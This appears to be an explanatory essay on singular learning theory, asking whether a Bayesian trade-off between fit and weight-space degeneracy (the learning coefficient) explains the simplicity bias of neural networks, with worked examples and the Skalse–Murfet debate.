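# Does an energy–entropy trade-off explain the simplicity bias of neural networks?

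## What is the simplicity bias of neural networks, and what would explain it?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions among the many that fit the training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A large network can match its examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which give useless answers on new inputs. Yet training usually finds one that gives useful answers. Researchers often attribute this to simplicity bias, but they mean different things by "simplicity" and disagree about where the bias comes from.

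One proposed explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. On this account, learning trades off how well a solution fits the data against the volume of nearby weight settings that fit about equally well, much as a physical system at a fixed temperature trades off energy against entropy.

### The puzzle

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images and scored between 85.75% and 89.31% on the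 test images, depending on which common methods for reducing overfitting were used. Training on the random labels required no change to the training settings and took only modestly longer.

The random-label result was a problem for the classical theory of learning, which explains good generalisation (good predictions on new data from the same source) by the limited range of available functions. If a class of functions is too small to fit arbitrary labels, a member that fits the real labels has probably captured a real pattern. A class that can fit pure noise offers no such assurance. Counting only the functions that training reaches doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary training did reach functions that fit the noise, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

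In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on functions that turn seven binary inputs into one binary output. The training set gave the correct output for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit it perfectly. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. Networks with a typical random starting point did far better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

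The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), compares a neural network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, to a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points. The network generalises, but by default nobody would expect the polynomial to. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that networks are not exceptional in this respect, because a polynomial can also generalise if given the right preference. He adds to the loss a penalty Σ_j γ^j w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ > 1, so that high powers of x are penalised more heavily than low ones. On three test problems, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as 2nd-order and 15th-order polynomials without it, at every training set size he tried.

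In that example, though, Wilson wrote the preference in by hand. Nobody deliberately writes one into a network, and turning off the explicit penalties in the CIFAR-10 experiment lowered accuracy by only a few points. The origin of the network's preference therefore still needs to be explained.

### Weights, functions and degeneracy

The symbol w stands for one setting of all the network's weights. The *parameter–function map* takes w to the function the network computes with those weights. The *loss* measures how badly that function does. Its average over the n training examples is the training loss L_n(w), and its average over everything the data source could produce is the population loss. The *excess loss* K(w) is the population loss at w minus the smallest value that any setting attains. People train networks with *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), a family of methods that repeatedly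 take a small random batch of examples and make the small change to the weights that lowers the loss on that batch fastest.

The parameter–function map is many-to-one, and this is where degeneracy comes in. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(u₁x) + v₂ tanh(u₂x).

Suppose the second unit alone already gives the right answer, and the first unit's output weight v₁ is zero. Then u₁ can take any value without changing the function, because the first unit's output is multiplied by zero. This gives a whole line of best settings instead of just one. At the point on that line where u₁ is also zero, changing either v₁ or u₁ alone has no effect, and changing both by a small amount δ raises the squared error only by something of order δ⁴, whereas changing an ordinary weight by δ would raise it by order δ². A setting of the weights is *degenerate*, or singular, if there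 are directions in which the error stays constant or rises more slowly than quadratically. The same thing happens on a larger scale in larger networks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the matrix version, in which a zero column in one layer's weight matrix lets the whole matching row of the previous matrix vary without changing the function.

The *learning coefficient* λ measures the slack. As ε goes to zero, the volume of settings with excess loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so nearly perfect settings are more plentiful and the region is more degenerate.

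The remaining terms are Bayesian. A *prior* is a probability distribution over w before any data arrive. The *posterior* is the distribution after n samples, and it is proportional to

prior(w) × exp(−n L_n(w)),

where the loss is the negative log-probability that the network assigned to the observed data. A region of weight space can therefore hold a lot of posterior probability for either of two reasons. Its settings may fit well, which makes the exponential large, or there may simply be a great many settings in it that fit tolerably. The first is the "energy" side of the trade and the second is the "entropy" side.

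A prior over weights induces a prior over functions through the parameter–function map. The prior probability of a function f is the probability that weights drawn from the prior compute f, so a function that many weight settings compute is more likely before any training.

### What "simple" has meant

At least four ideas go under the name, and papers on simplicity bias do not always say which one they have in mind.

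The oldest of these notions of simplicity is a small number of *effective parameters*. Wilson's version is the sum of h_i/(h_i + α), where α is a fixed constant and the h_i are the eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. These eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so a sharply curved direction adds nearly one to the sum and a flat direction adds nearly zero. The learning coefficient is also a measure of this kind, but it uses volume instead of curvature.

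Another notion of simplicity is *low frequency*. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that deep networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function sooner than the rapidly oscillating ones. A third notion is *low rank*, meaning that the weight matrices act along few independent directions. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) surveys low-rank results, which are common for purely linear networks but fairly rare for the non-linear ones used in practice.

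Finally, a function can be simple in the sense that a *short program* computes it. The Kolmogorov complexity C(f) of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it on a fixed universal machine. No algorithm can compute C(f) in general, so experimenters use a compression-based measure instead. Mingard and colleagues, for instance, write a function's 128 outputs as a string of bits and apply a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to the methods used in ordinary file compression.

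These measures often agree, but they don't have to. The function sin(1000x) takes one line of code but oscillates rapidly. The rule "return the input unchanged" has about the shortest program possible, but its matrix has full rank. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter but infinite capacity by the classical measure. Even a single measure can rank two functions differently depending on where it is applied. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) reports that changes which improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to give functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class.

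Program length also has a problem, because it depends on the programming language. The usual reply is that switching languages adds only a constant, but in *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith is not sure when such constants can be ignored. He also warns against "trivial simplicity", which means calling a hypothesis simple because it has a high prior probability. Simple hypotheses are then more likely at the outset by definition, which explains nothing. This warning also applies to singular learning theory. Levine notes that when the theory is described as a preference for simpler solutions, "simpler" means a smaller λ. If it means only that, the claim that Bayesian learning favours simple solutions is nearly the same as the claim that it favours regions with a lot of volume.

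A simple function is not always a good one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that separates water birds from land birds. Water in the background is a simple cue that works for most of the photographs, but a classifier that relies on it will fail on a duck in a field. With few training examples, the simplicity bias pushes the classifier to rely on the background instead of the bird.

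Researchers dispute whether simplicity explains generalisation even in the favourable cases. Wilson points to theorems that bound a model's expected error by its training error plus a term that grows with the model's compressed size. These theorems give useful guarantees for networks with millions of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data also compress well, which is an assumption about the data. They seem to be right. The theorems hold for any data, but their guarantees are weak when the labels are random. No fact about networks alone can guarantee that real-world labels have short descriptions, so an explanation of the simplicity bias can be at most part of an explanation of why networks generalise.

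### The proposed explanation and what it needs

Singular learning theory offers the following explanation. The posterior weight of a region of weight space depends on how well the region fits the data and how degenerate it is. With limited data, a more degenerate region can therefore have more posterior weight than one that fits somewhat better. A formula for the *free energy*, which is minus the logarithm of a region's total posterior weight, gives the exact trade-off. Networks in degenerate regions tend to compute simple functions, and trained networks behave roughly like draws from the posterior, so trained networks tend to compute simple functions too.

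How much this would explain depends on the question. In the 2023 comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, distinguished two questions that people tend to treat as one. The first is how it is *possible* for a model with far too many parameters to generalise well. The second is why neural networks *in particular*, out of all such models, do so on the kinds of data people care about.

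Murfet thought the theory came close to settling the question of possibility. In the classical large-sample result, a Bayesian learner with d parameters and n samples has an expected error about d/(2n) above the best attainable. In a degenerate model this excess is about λ/n, and λ can be much smaller than d/2, so a model with many parameters can have much less excess error than the classical result predicts. His view came with conditions, including that real datasets are large enough for the limiting formulas to apply and that the Bayesian notion of error tracks the test error that practitioners measure.

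He conceded most of the argument about neural networks. The theory covers any sufficiently smooth model with degenerate settings, good or bad, and in 2023 it had only a handful of results specific to networks. He thought it did reduce the question of why networks generalise on natural data to, roughly, the question of why natural data lead them to regions with low λ. He did not claim to know the answer. Skalse agreed that this was the real disagreement. He added that he had never found the question of possibility very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, and the number of parameters would hardly matter.

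Mingard and colleagues distinguish a "first-order" question, why high-capacity models generalise at all, from a "second-order" question, how to improve a network that already does. Both of Murfet's questions fall under the first-order one, because they concern where the bias comes from and why it so often suits the data.

The simplicity bias belongs with Murfet's harder question, and to reach it the explanation has to hold at four points:

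- The posterior puts more of its weight on regions with low λ.
- It does so at the sample sizes that people actually train with.
- Regions with low λ compute simple functions, in some sense of "simple" that was not defined by λ in the first place.
- Training with SGD ends in a given kind of region about as often as the posterior would predict.

The links differ greatly in how well they are supported. Watanabe proved a version of the first, showing that among settings that fit the truth equally well, the posterior's share for the most degenerate ones grows with n. But his result holds in the limit of unlimited data, and fit can be traded for degeneracy only before that limit, while greater degeneracy can still outweigh a slightly worse fit, so sample size needs its own link. Skalse disputes the link between λ and simplicity by constructing a learning machine in which the more complicated function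 has the lower λ. He accepts the step from the posterior to SGD, which he considers well supported by experiment, whereas Levine calls it a central open question.

Two other explanations of the simplicity bias do not involve λ. One attributes the bias to the prior over functions, so that a network with random weights already tends to compute a simple function. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) cites work on untrained networks to support this explanation against what it describes as a widespread belief that SGD is responsible. The other explanation attributes the bias to the path SGD takes through weight space during training. For example, Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models SGD converges to a solution with small weights, even though the loss has no term that favours small weights.

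Skalse extends his objection using the first of these rival explanations. He thinks low λ and simple functions probably do go together in real networks. But to establish this, he would add the assumption that the parameter–function map favours simple functions, and he argues that this assumption would explain the bias without singular learning theory.

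## How does a Bayesian posterior trade fit against degeneracy?

The claim that a posterior puts more of its weight on regions with low λ comes from estimating an integral that adds up the posterior weight of every parameter setting in a region. Most of the estimate needs only basic calculus, and a theorem of Watanabe's extends it to the degenerate loss surfaces of neural networks.

### The volume law

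If a single weight w lies between −1 and 1 and has excess loss K(w) = w², the settings with K(w) below a tolerance ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If K(w) = w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, 1% of all settings fall within the tolerance in the quadratic case and 10% in the quartic case. At ε = 0.00000001, 0.01% do in the quadratic case and 1% in the quartic case. The quartic share is 10 times the quadratic share at the first tolerance and 100 times at the second, and the ratio keeps growing as the tolerance shrinks.

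The exponents 1/2 and 1/4 are the learning coefficients of the two valleys. Watanabe proved that the same kind of law holds far more generally:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here V(ε) is the volume of settings with excess loss below ε, c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the law to a small ball around one minimum w*, measuring loss relative to its value at w*. The resulting exponent is the local learning coefficient.

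The logarithm appears when flat directions cross. Levine's example is K(a, b) = a²b² on a square, which is zero along both axes. The area with K below ε is 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. An ordinary two-dimensional bowl has λ = 1. The idle hidden unit from the previous section has the same crossing shape where both of its weights are zero, provided the other unit's weights stay fixed.

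For harder cases, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, define λ through the function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior density. The largest value of z at which this function blows up is −λ. With a constant prior, K = w² gives a multiple of 1/(2z + 1), which blows up at −1/2, and K = w⁴ gives a multiple of 1/(4z + 1), which blows up at −1/4. For a²b² the integral is a multiple of 1/(2z + 1)², and the square is the source of m = 2.

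These integrals are easy because K is a product of powers. A sum such as w₁² + w₂² is not, but Hironaka proved that a suitable change of coordinates turns any analytic K into a product. For this sum, setting w₁ = r and w₂ = rs gives K = r²(1 + s²) and multiplies the area element by r. When K behaves like r^(2k), and the prior and volume element together behave like r^h, the exponent is (h + 1)/(2k). If several coordinates give different exponents, λ is the smallest. Here h = 1 and k = 1, so λ = 1, as expected for a two-dimensional bowl.

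In the simplest degenerate case, K is a sum of squares in d′ of the d directions and constant in the rest. Then λ = d′/2, half the number of directions in which K varies. Murfet and colleagues use this case to distinguish λ from the more familiar idea of a "flat minimum". If K = c₁w₁² + … + c_d′ w_d′², the curvatures c₁, …, c_d′ affect only the constant in front of the volume law, not the exponent λ, so a minimum can be very wide and still have the largest possible λ. Stretching a coordinate also changes only the constant, and Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of variables alters λ. In a general network 2λ need not be a whole number, so counting directions is only a guide to λ.

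### From volume to free energy

The unnormalised posterior weight of a region W is

Z_n(W) = ∫_W exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and its free energy is F_n(W) = −log Z_n(W). Free energies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A region whose free energy is one nat lower holds e ≈ 2.7 times as much posterior probability.

Let w* be the best setting in W. For large n, taking the factor exp(−n L_n(w*)) outside the integral leaves roughly the integral of exp(−nK(w)) φ(w), with K measured from the region's minimum. The exponential is close to 1 where K is much smaller than 1/n and close to 0 where K is much larger, so the integral roughly equals the volume of settings with K below 1/n. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). For K = w² the exact answer is √π · n^(−1/2), and for K = w⁴ it is about 1.81 · n^(−1/4), so the estimate has the correct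 powers of n and is off only in the constants.

Taking minus the logarithm of everything gives Watanabe's free energy formula for the region:

F_n(W) = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + terms that stay bounded.

Replacing the training loss with K takes some care, because n samples give only a noisy estimate of how much worse w is than w*. To control this noise, Watanabe's theorem assumes that the variance of the per-sample difference in loss is at most a fixed multiple of K(w). The noise summed over n samples is then of order √(nK(w)). Where K is about 1/n, this is of order one, so the noise is absorbed into the bounded terms. The theorem also requires K to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. *A short 'derivation' of Watanabe's Free Energy Formula* sketches the rest of the proof in the language of physics, treating the region around each minimum as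 a "macrostate" made up of many individual parameter settings.

The formula replaces the older Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians use to compare models. In the same units, the BIC is n L_n + (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters. Its derivation uses the Laplace approximation, which treats the loss near its minimum as a quadratic bowl and the posterior as a Gaussian. The Gaussian's width shrinks like n^(−1/2) in each of the d directions, so each parameter adds (1/2) log n.

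This penalty is absurdly large for a neural network. For Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which has 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, it is about 8.9 million nats. Guessing every label at random gives a total loss of only about 115,000 nats, so the BIC would rank random guessing above the network even if the network fit every label perfectly. Murfet and colleagues trace this result to a mathematical error. The BIC relies on the Laplace approximation, which holds only for *regular* models, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best setting. In singular models, λ replaces d/2 and can be much smaller.

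In a regular model the coefficient of log n is d/2 everywhere, so the penalty can favour one model over another but not one region of a model over another region. In a singular model the coefficient is λ, which varies from region to region. This matters for simplicity bias because a single network then contains solutions with different penalties, and the posterior weighs them against each other.

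### Energy and entropy

In physics, a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Plummer (2026), in *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, translates these terms to Bayesian learning. The energy of a parameter setting w is its total loss on the sample, n L_n(w), and an ordinary posterior has temperature 1. Equivalently, the energy is the average loss L_n(w) and the temperature is 1/n, so collecting more data lowers the temperature.

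The entropy follows from the definition of the posterior. The log of the posterior density at w is log φ(w) − n L_n(w) + F_n. Averaging this over the posterior and rearranging gives

F_n = (average of n L_n(w)) + D(posterior ‖ prior),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the posterior density to the prior density. It is never negative. In physics, free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. With the temperature at 1, the entropy must be −D(posterior ‖ prior). It is zero when the data have taught the learner nothing, and it falls as the posterior narrows. This identity is exact for every n and every model.

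Only the sizes of the two parts need the large-sample theory. Settings drawn from the posterior have slightly more loss than the best setting w*, and in total this excess stays bounded as n grows. If sampling noise is ignored, it is λ nats. The average energy is therefore n L_n(w*) plus a bounded amount, and the growing part of the free energy that remains must come from the entropy:

entropy ≈ −λ log n.

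Within a region, this calculation uses the original prior, rescaled to add up to one over that region. A *lower* λ means a *higher* entropy. The sign is easy to get wrong because Lau and colleagues write "entropy" under λ in their formula, referring to the entropy's contribution to the free energy, which has the opposite sign.

We can check the approximation −λ log n on the one-weight valleys. With a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1 and n = 10,000, the exact entropy is −4.2 nats for K = w² and −2.2 nats for K = w⁴, ignoring sampling noise. The approximation gives −4.6 and −2.3. In effect, the data have shrunk the plausible part of the interval by a factor of about 68 for K = w² and about 9 for K = w⁴.

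Murfet and colleagues also interpret λ physically, as the rate at which average energy rises with temperature. If the temperature of the posterior rises by a small amount ΔT, the average energy rises by about λΔT. When K is a sum of d′ squares, each direction that matters contributes half a unit of energy per unit of temperature, as in the classical rule for a physical system with d′ quadratic degrees of freedom. In a region with low λ, the average energy rises slowly with temperature because most ways of changing the parameters barely increase the loss.

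### Equal losses and unequal losses

"The posterior prefers low λ" can mean either of two things, and writers often run them together.

Suppose that two phases, regions around two kinds of solution, have exactly the same best loss. The loss terms cancel, and the posterior odds in favour of the phase with the lower λ are proportional to

n^Δλ,

where Δλ is the difference between the learning coefficients (taking m = 1 for both). If Δλ = 3, going from 500 samples to 10,000 multiplies the odds by 20³ = 8,000. More data only strengthen the preference, which is the result of Watanabe's mentioned earlier. No trade takes place, since the degenerate phase gives up nothing in fit.

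However, the tie has to hold on the sample, and equal population loss doesn't guarantee that. If two phases with the same population loss make different predictions, their average losses on a sample typically differ by order 1/√n. Their total losses then differ by order √n nats, which outgrows any multiple of log n. Watanabe's theorem avoids this problem because, when the model can represent the truth, every best setting gives the true distribution. But two tied phases then make identical predictions on everything the data source can produce. They may use different internal mechanisms, which Levine points out can disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Since their predictions are the same on familiar inputs, a bias towards simple *functions*, rather than towards particular ways of computing the same function, has to come from phases that fit unequally well.

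Now suppose that the degenerate phase fits worse, with a best loss higher by ΔL per sample. Leaving out the bounded terms, its lead over the better-fitting phase, in nats, is

Δλ log n − n ΔL.

The entropy advantage grows like log n, whereas the energy disadvantage grows like n, so the better fit must win in the end. The two balance at the *critical sample size* n_cr, where

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL.

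For example, if Δλ = 3 and ΔL = 0.01, the loss gap means that the degenerate phase gives correct outputs about 1% less probability, on a geometric average.

| Samples n | Entropy advantage (3 log n) | Energy disadvantage (0.01 n) | Lead of the degenerate phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 12.8 |
| 300 | 17.1 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| 500 | 18.6 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| 2,325 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 0 |
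| 10,000 | 27.6 | 100.0 | −72.4 |

The critical sample size is about 2,300. At n = 500 the degenerate phase leads by 13.6 nats and holds more than 800,000 times as much posterior probability as its rival, even though it fits worse. At n = 10,000 it trails by 72 nats, and its share is negligible. The lead is greatest at n = Δλ/ΔL, which is 300 here, and shrinks from then on. (The equation for n_cr has another root just above n = 1, where a large-sample formula means nothing.)

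A real posterior would not switch at exactly 2,325 samples. If the better-fitting phase contains the truth and the two phases make similar predictions, the per-sample difference in log-probability has a variance of about 2ΔL. Near the crossing, the random part of the summed difference is about 7 nats. The worse-fitting phase's lead is shrinking there by a little under 0.01 nats per sample, so an unusual dataset can move the switch by several hundred samples in either direction.

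The bounded terms of the free energy formula also matter. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, write the difference between these terms as Δc and estimate it from the prior density at each phase's best setting. They describe the constants as not well understood. In the worked case, a constant of 3 nats in favour of the degenerate phase moves n_cr to about 2,700, and the same amount against it moves n_cr to about 2,000. These shifts are modest, but a constant of 100 nats in favour of the degenerate phase would move n_cr to about 12,800. With a Gaussian prior of unit width, the constant includes half the squared distance of a solution from the origin, so large constants can easily arise in a network with many weights.

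### The size of a region

A region with low λ can be smaller than one with higher λ, although the word "entropy" suggests otherwise. Suppose the prior has the same density in two valleys, a quartic one with K = w⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1 and a regular one ten times as wide, with K = w²/100 on the interval from −10 to 10. The wide valley has ten times the prior mass. It also contains more settings with excess loss below ε when ε is above 0.0001. For smaller ε, the quartic valley contains more, because its volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. As data accumulate, the wide valley holds more of the posterior until n reaches roughly 10,000, after which the quartic valley holds more.

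Width and λ affect different terms of the free energy. Chen and colleagues split each phase's contribution into the region's total prior mass and a free energy computed with the prior rescaled to that region. The prior mass enters as its negative log, which does not depend on n. It gives the wide valley a constant advantage of log 10, or 2.3 nats. The quartic valley's advantage from λ is ¼ log n, which is small at first but eventually exceeds any constant.

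Murfet, a co-author of both Chen and colleagues' paper and Lau and colleagues' paper, interprets λ as the information needed to refine a setting that is already nearly right. Lau and colleagues describe λ informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Each halving takes half a bit in the quadratic valley and a quarter of a bit in the quartic valley. For sample size n, tightening the tolerance from 1/n to 1/(n+1) takes about λ/n nats, the same λ/n that appears in the formula for a Bayesian learner's expected error. When λ is lower, each further improvement reduces entropy by less, wherever the region started.

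This limits what λ can explain. If a learner ends up in a certain kind of solution because that kind fills most of weight space from the outset, the effect appears in the constant term of the free energy formula, which has no general expression. λ, the coefficient of log n, describes what happens later, as the data concentrate the posterior near the lowest-loss points in each region.

### Where the idea came from

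Vijay Balasubramanian outlined this trade in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on The Space of Probability Distributions* (1997). He treated 1/N as a temperature, where N is the number of data points, and derived the (d/2) log N penalty from fluctuations around the best parameter setting. He then predicted "phase transitions" from a competition between entropy (simplicity) and energy (accuracy), with simple solutions dominating at small N and accurate ones at large N. He noted that this could happen between solutions of a single model, not only between rival models.

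His formula was still the one for regular models, though. All solutions of one model had the same (d/2) log N term, so they could differ in simplicity only through a curvature term that did not grow with N, which he called robustness. He recognised that the expansion fails where some curvatures are zero. He proposed integrating over the flat directions separately and left examples for later work. That approach suits a smooth curve or surface of best settings, but it does not obviously extend to crossings like the one in a²b².

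The advantage of degenerate solutions depends on counting weight settings rather than distributions. Balasubramanian argued that a fair prior should give equal weight to distinguishable distributions, which leads to Jeffreys' prior. Consider a model that predicts a normally distributed quantity with mean w², when the true mean is zero. Then K is proportional to w⁴, and an even prior over w gives λ = 1/4. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |w| and vanishes at w = 0. With h = 1 and k = 2, the rule for exponents gives λ = 2/4 = 1/2, the regular value. The degenerate point had an advantage because many values of w give nearly the same distribution, and Jeffreys' prior cancels this repetition. The usual Gaussian priors on a network's weights do not cancel it, so degenerate solutions keep their entropy.

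Watanabe had defined the learning coefficient, λ, by 2001. Chen and colleagues credit section 7.6 of his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, with the idea of comparing parts of one parameter space by their free energies. With λ in the free energy formula, solutions of one model could differ in the log n term, which Balasubramanian's expansion did not allow.

Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) applied the physical picture to deep learning without that correction in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*. They defined the entropy of a minimum as −(1/2N) Σ log h_i, where N is here the number of parameters and the h_i are the eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Wide minima have small eigenvalues and so high entropy. In their free energy, the number of parameters divided by the number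 of samples acts as the temperature. When a network has far more parameters than samples, the temperature is high, and a wide, shallow minimum can outweigh a deep, narrow one. To test the link with generalisation, they trained a network of 1,320 parameters 50 times on 500 shrunken pictures of aeroplanes and cars. Every run fitted the training pictures perfectly, and the solutions with higher entropy tended to make fewer errors on new pictures.

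Because of the logarithm, an eigenvalue of zero makes this entropy infinite, and degenerate minima have zero eigenvalues. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues acknowledged that their assumption of nonzero eigenvalues often fails in networks with more parameters than data. In their experiment, about a tenth of the eigenvalues were slightly negative. They took the largest magnitude among these as the scale of numerical error and ignored every eigenvalue below it. This makes the entropy finite by leaving out the nearly flat directions that make λ low.

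Chen and colleagues call the 2018 argument an incorrect application of the Laplace approximation. Murfet and colleagues had already shown how this type of entropy fails. It compares the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a tolerance t of the minimum with the standard volume t^(d/2). If only d′ of the d directions affect the loss, the result contains the term ((d − d′)/2) log t, so the entropy of the minimum depends on the tolerance the researcher chose. The correlation with test error may well be real, but it concerns curvature in the directions that remained after the cleaning, so it isn't evidence for a trade governed by λ.

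Chen and colleagues gave the argument its present form, which they call "internal model selection". They divide one network's weight space into phases, give each phase the free energy n L_n(w*) + λ log n + constant, and look for the critical sample sizes at which the order of the phases changes. (For transitions caused by a change in the prior or the true distribution instead of n, they cite Liam Carroll's 2021 University of Melbourne master's thesis.) They acknowledge a tension in their method, since the free energy formula holds in the limit of unlimited data but every critical sample size is finite. They tested the method on a small network known as the toy model of superposition.

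## Does the trade-off hold at realistic sample sizes, and has it been observed?

Watanabe's free energy formula holds as the number of samples n goes to infinity, but simplicity bias matters most when data are scarce. This mismatch is one of Skalse's main objections in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He argues that good generalisation needs no special explanation with unlimited data, because a classical theorem guarantees it for any learner that minimises training error over a class of functions with a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). The puzzle, in his view, is why networks generalise well even when the data have not yet ruled out the bad functions.

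Murfet replied that the accuracy of a limiting formula at a given n is an empirical question. He said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at small n in the toy model of superposition, but he left open whether it would be useful for large language models and their datasets.

### Where the formula can fail

As n grows, λ log n eventually exceeds any constant, but it grows slowly. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats for each unit of difference in λ, and the constants in a large network can be much larger than that. Suppose that two solutions for the 1.65-million-weight CIFAR-10 network have average squared weights of 1.00 and 1.01. Under a Gaussian prior of unit width, their log prior densities differ by about 8,250 nats. With 50,000 training images, log n is 10.8, so their learning coefficients would have to differ by about 760 to offset that gap.

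The formula also assumes that n grows while the number of parameters d stays fixed, whereas large networks often have more parameters than samples. Linear regression shows how much this can matter. Take 100 samples and 10,000 weights, with a standard normal prior on each weight and unit variance for the inputs and the noise. The free energy has an exact expression in this case, and the part that corresponds to λ log n is

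½ log det(I + XXᵀ),

where X is the 100 × 10,000 matrix of inputs. This comes to about 460 nats. The limiting formula, with λ = d/2, gives about 23,000. One hundred samples can pin down at most 100 directions in weight space, so the real penalty is far smaller than the number of weights suggests.

The CIFAR-10 network also has more weights than its training data can constrain. Even if each training image fixed all nine independent class probabilities, the training set would impose only 450,000 constraints on 1.65 million weights. That would typically leave more than a million directions in weight space along which the training loss stays constant but the population loss may change. The posterior depends on the training loss, but λ depends on the population loss, and the two losses can have very different geometry when n is smaller than d. Murfet considers the infinite-data limit one of the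 main open questions about the theory. He referred Skalse to 2023 papers by his colleague Liam Hodgkinson, who has worked with co-authors on "interpolating" models, which have enough parameters to fit every sample exactly.

### Geometry at the scale 1/n

Differences in excess loss much smaller than 1/n have almost no effect on the posterior. This helps the theory, because a solution can act as if it were degenerate without being exactly so.

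Take a single weight with

K(w) = δw² + w⁴, where δ = 0.0001.

Strictly speaking, this valley is regular, with λ = 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero. But the quadratic term exceeds the quartic one only where w² < δ, and there K is below 2δ², or 2 × 10⁻⁸. Losses that small have little effect on the posterior until n is near 1/δ², or 10⁸.

The effective λ at a given n is the rate at which the free energy rises with log n. If we ignore sampling noise, it equals n times the posterior average of K. For this valley, the effective λ changes with n as follows.

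| Samples n | Effective λ |
|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.252 |
| 10⁶ | 0.266 |
| 10⁸ | 0.367 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.493 |

Up to about a million samples, the valley is almost indistinguishable from a quartic valley, which has λ = 1/4. At n = 50,000, it holds about 15 times as much posterior probability as an ordinary valley K = w² with the same prior density. In the limiting theory, both valleys have the same λ and the whole difference is in the constant term, corresponding to a probability ratio that eventually reaches 100. An advantage that looks like a lower λ at one sample size can therefore become a constant at a larger one.

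This makes the theory more plausible for real networks, whose weights are rarely exactly zero or exactly redundant. It also makes the theory harder to apply, because a λ calculated from the exact algebra of a network may be wrong for a given dataset, and the equation for the critical sample size assumes that each phase's effective λ stays roughly constant over the relevant range of n.

### Losses that are not analytic

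Watanabe's theorem requires an analytic loss. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a corner at zero, so their losses are not analytic. Skalse does not consider this a serious problem on its own, because smooth functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely. He worries about combining the smoothness assumption with the infinite-data limit. The theory predicts that the posterior will eventually concentrate at the most singular points, such as places where valleys of low loss cross. He argues that the posterior may not concentrate there if one or both assumptions fail.

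The loss min(a², b²) illustrates his concern. Like a²b², it is zero along both axes. On the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the central box where both are below 0.1 in size covers 1% of the area. At n = 50,000, this box contains about 28% of the settings with loss below 1/n for a²b², but only about 10% for min(a², b²). As n grows, the share approaches 100% for a²b², because its smooth surface is flatter near the origin, but stays near 10% for min(a², b²).

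None of the replies to Skalse dealt with ReLU directly, but the argument about scale applies to it. The smooth function log(1 + exp(βx))/β never differs from ReLU by more than log(2)/β. With a large enough β, the losses of the smoothed and ReLU networks differ by much less than 1/n, so the networks have practically the same posterior at that n. ReLU's corner is therefore not a problem at any fixed sample size, but λ computed for the smoothed network in the limit may reflect features too fine for the data to resolve.

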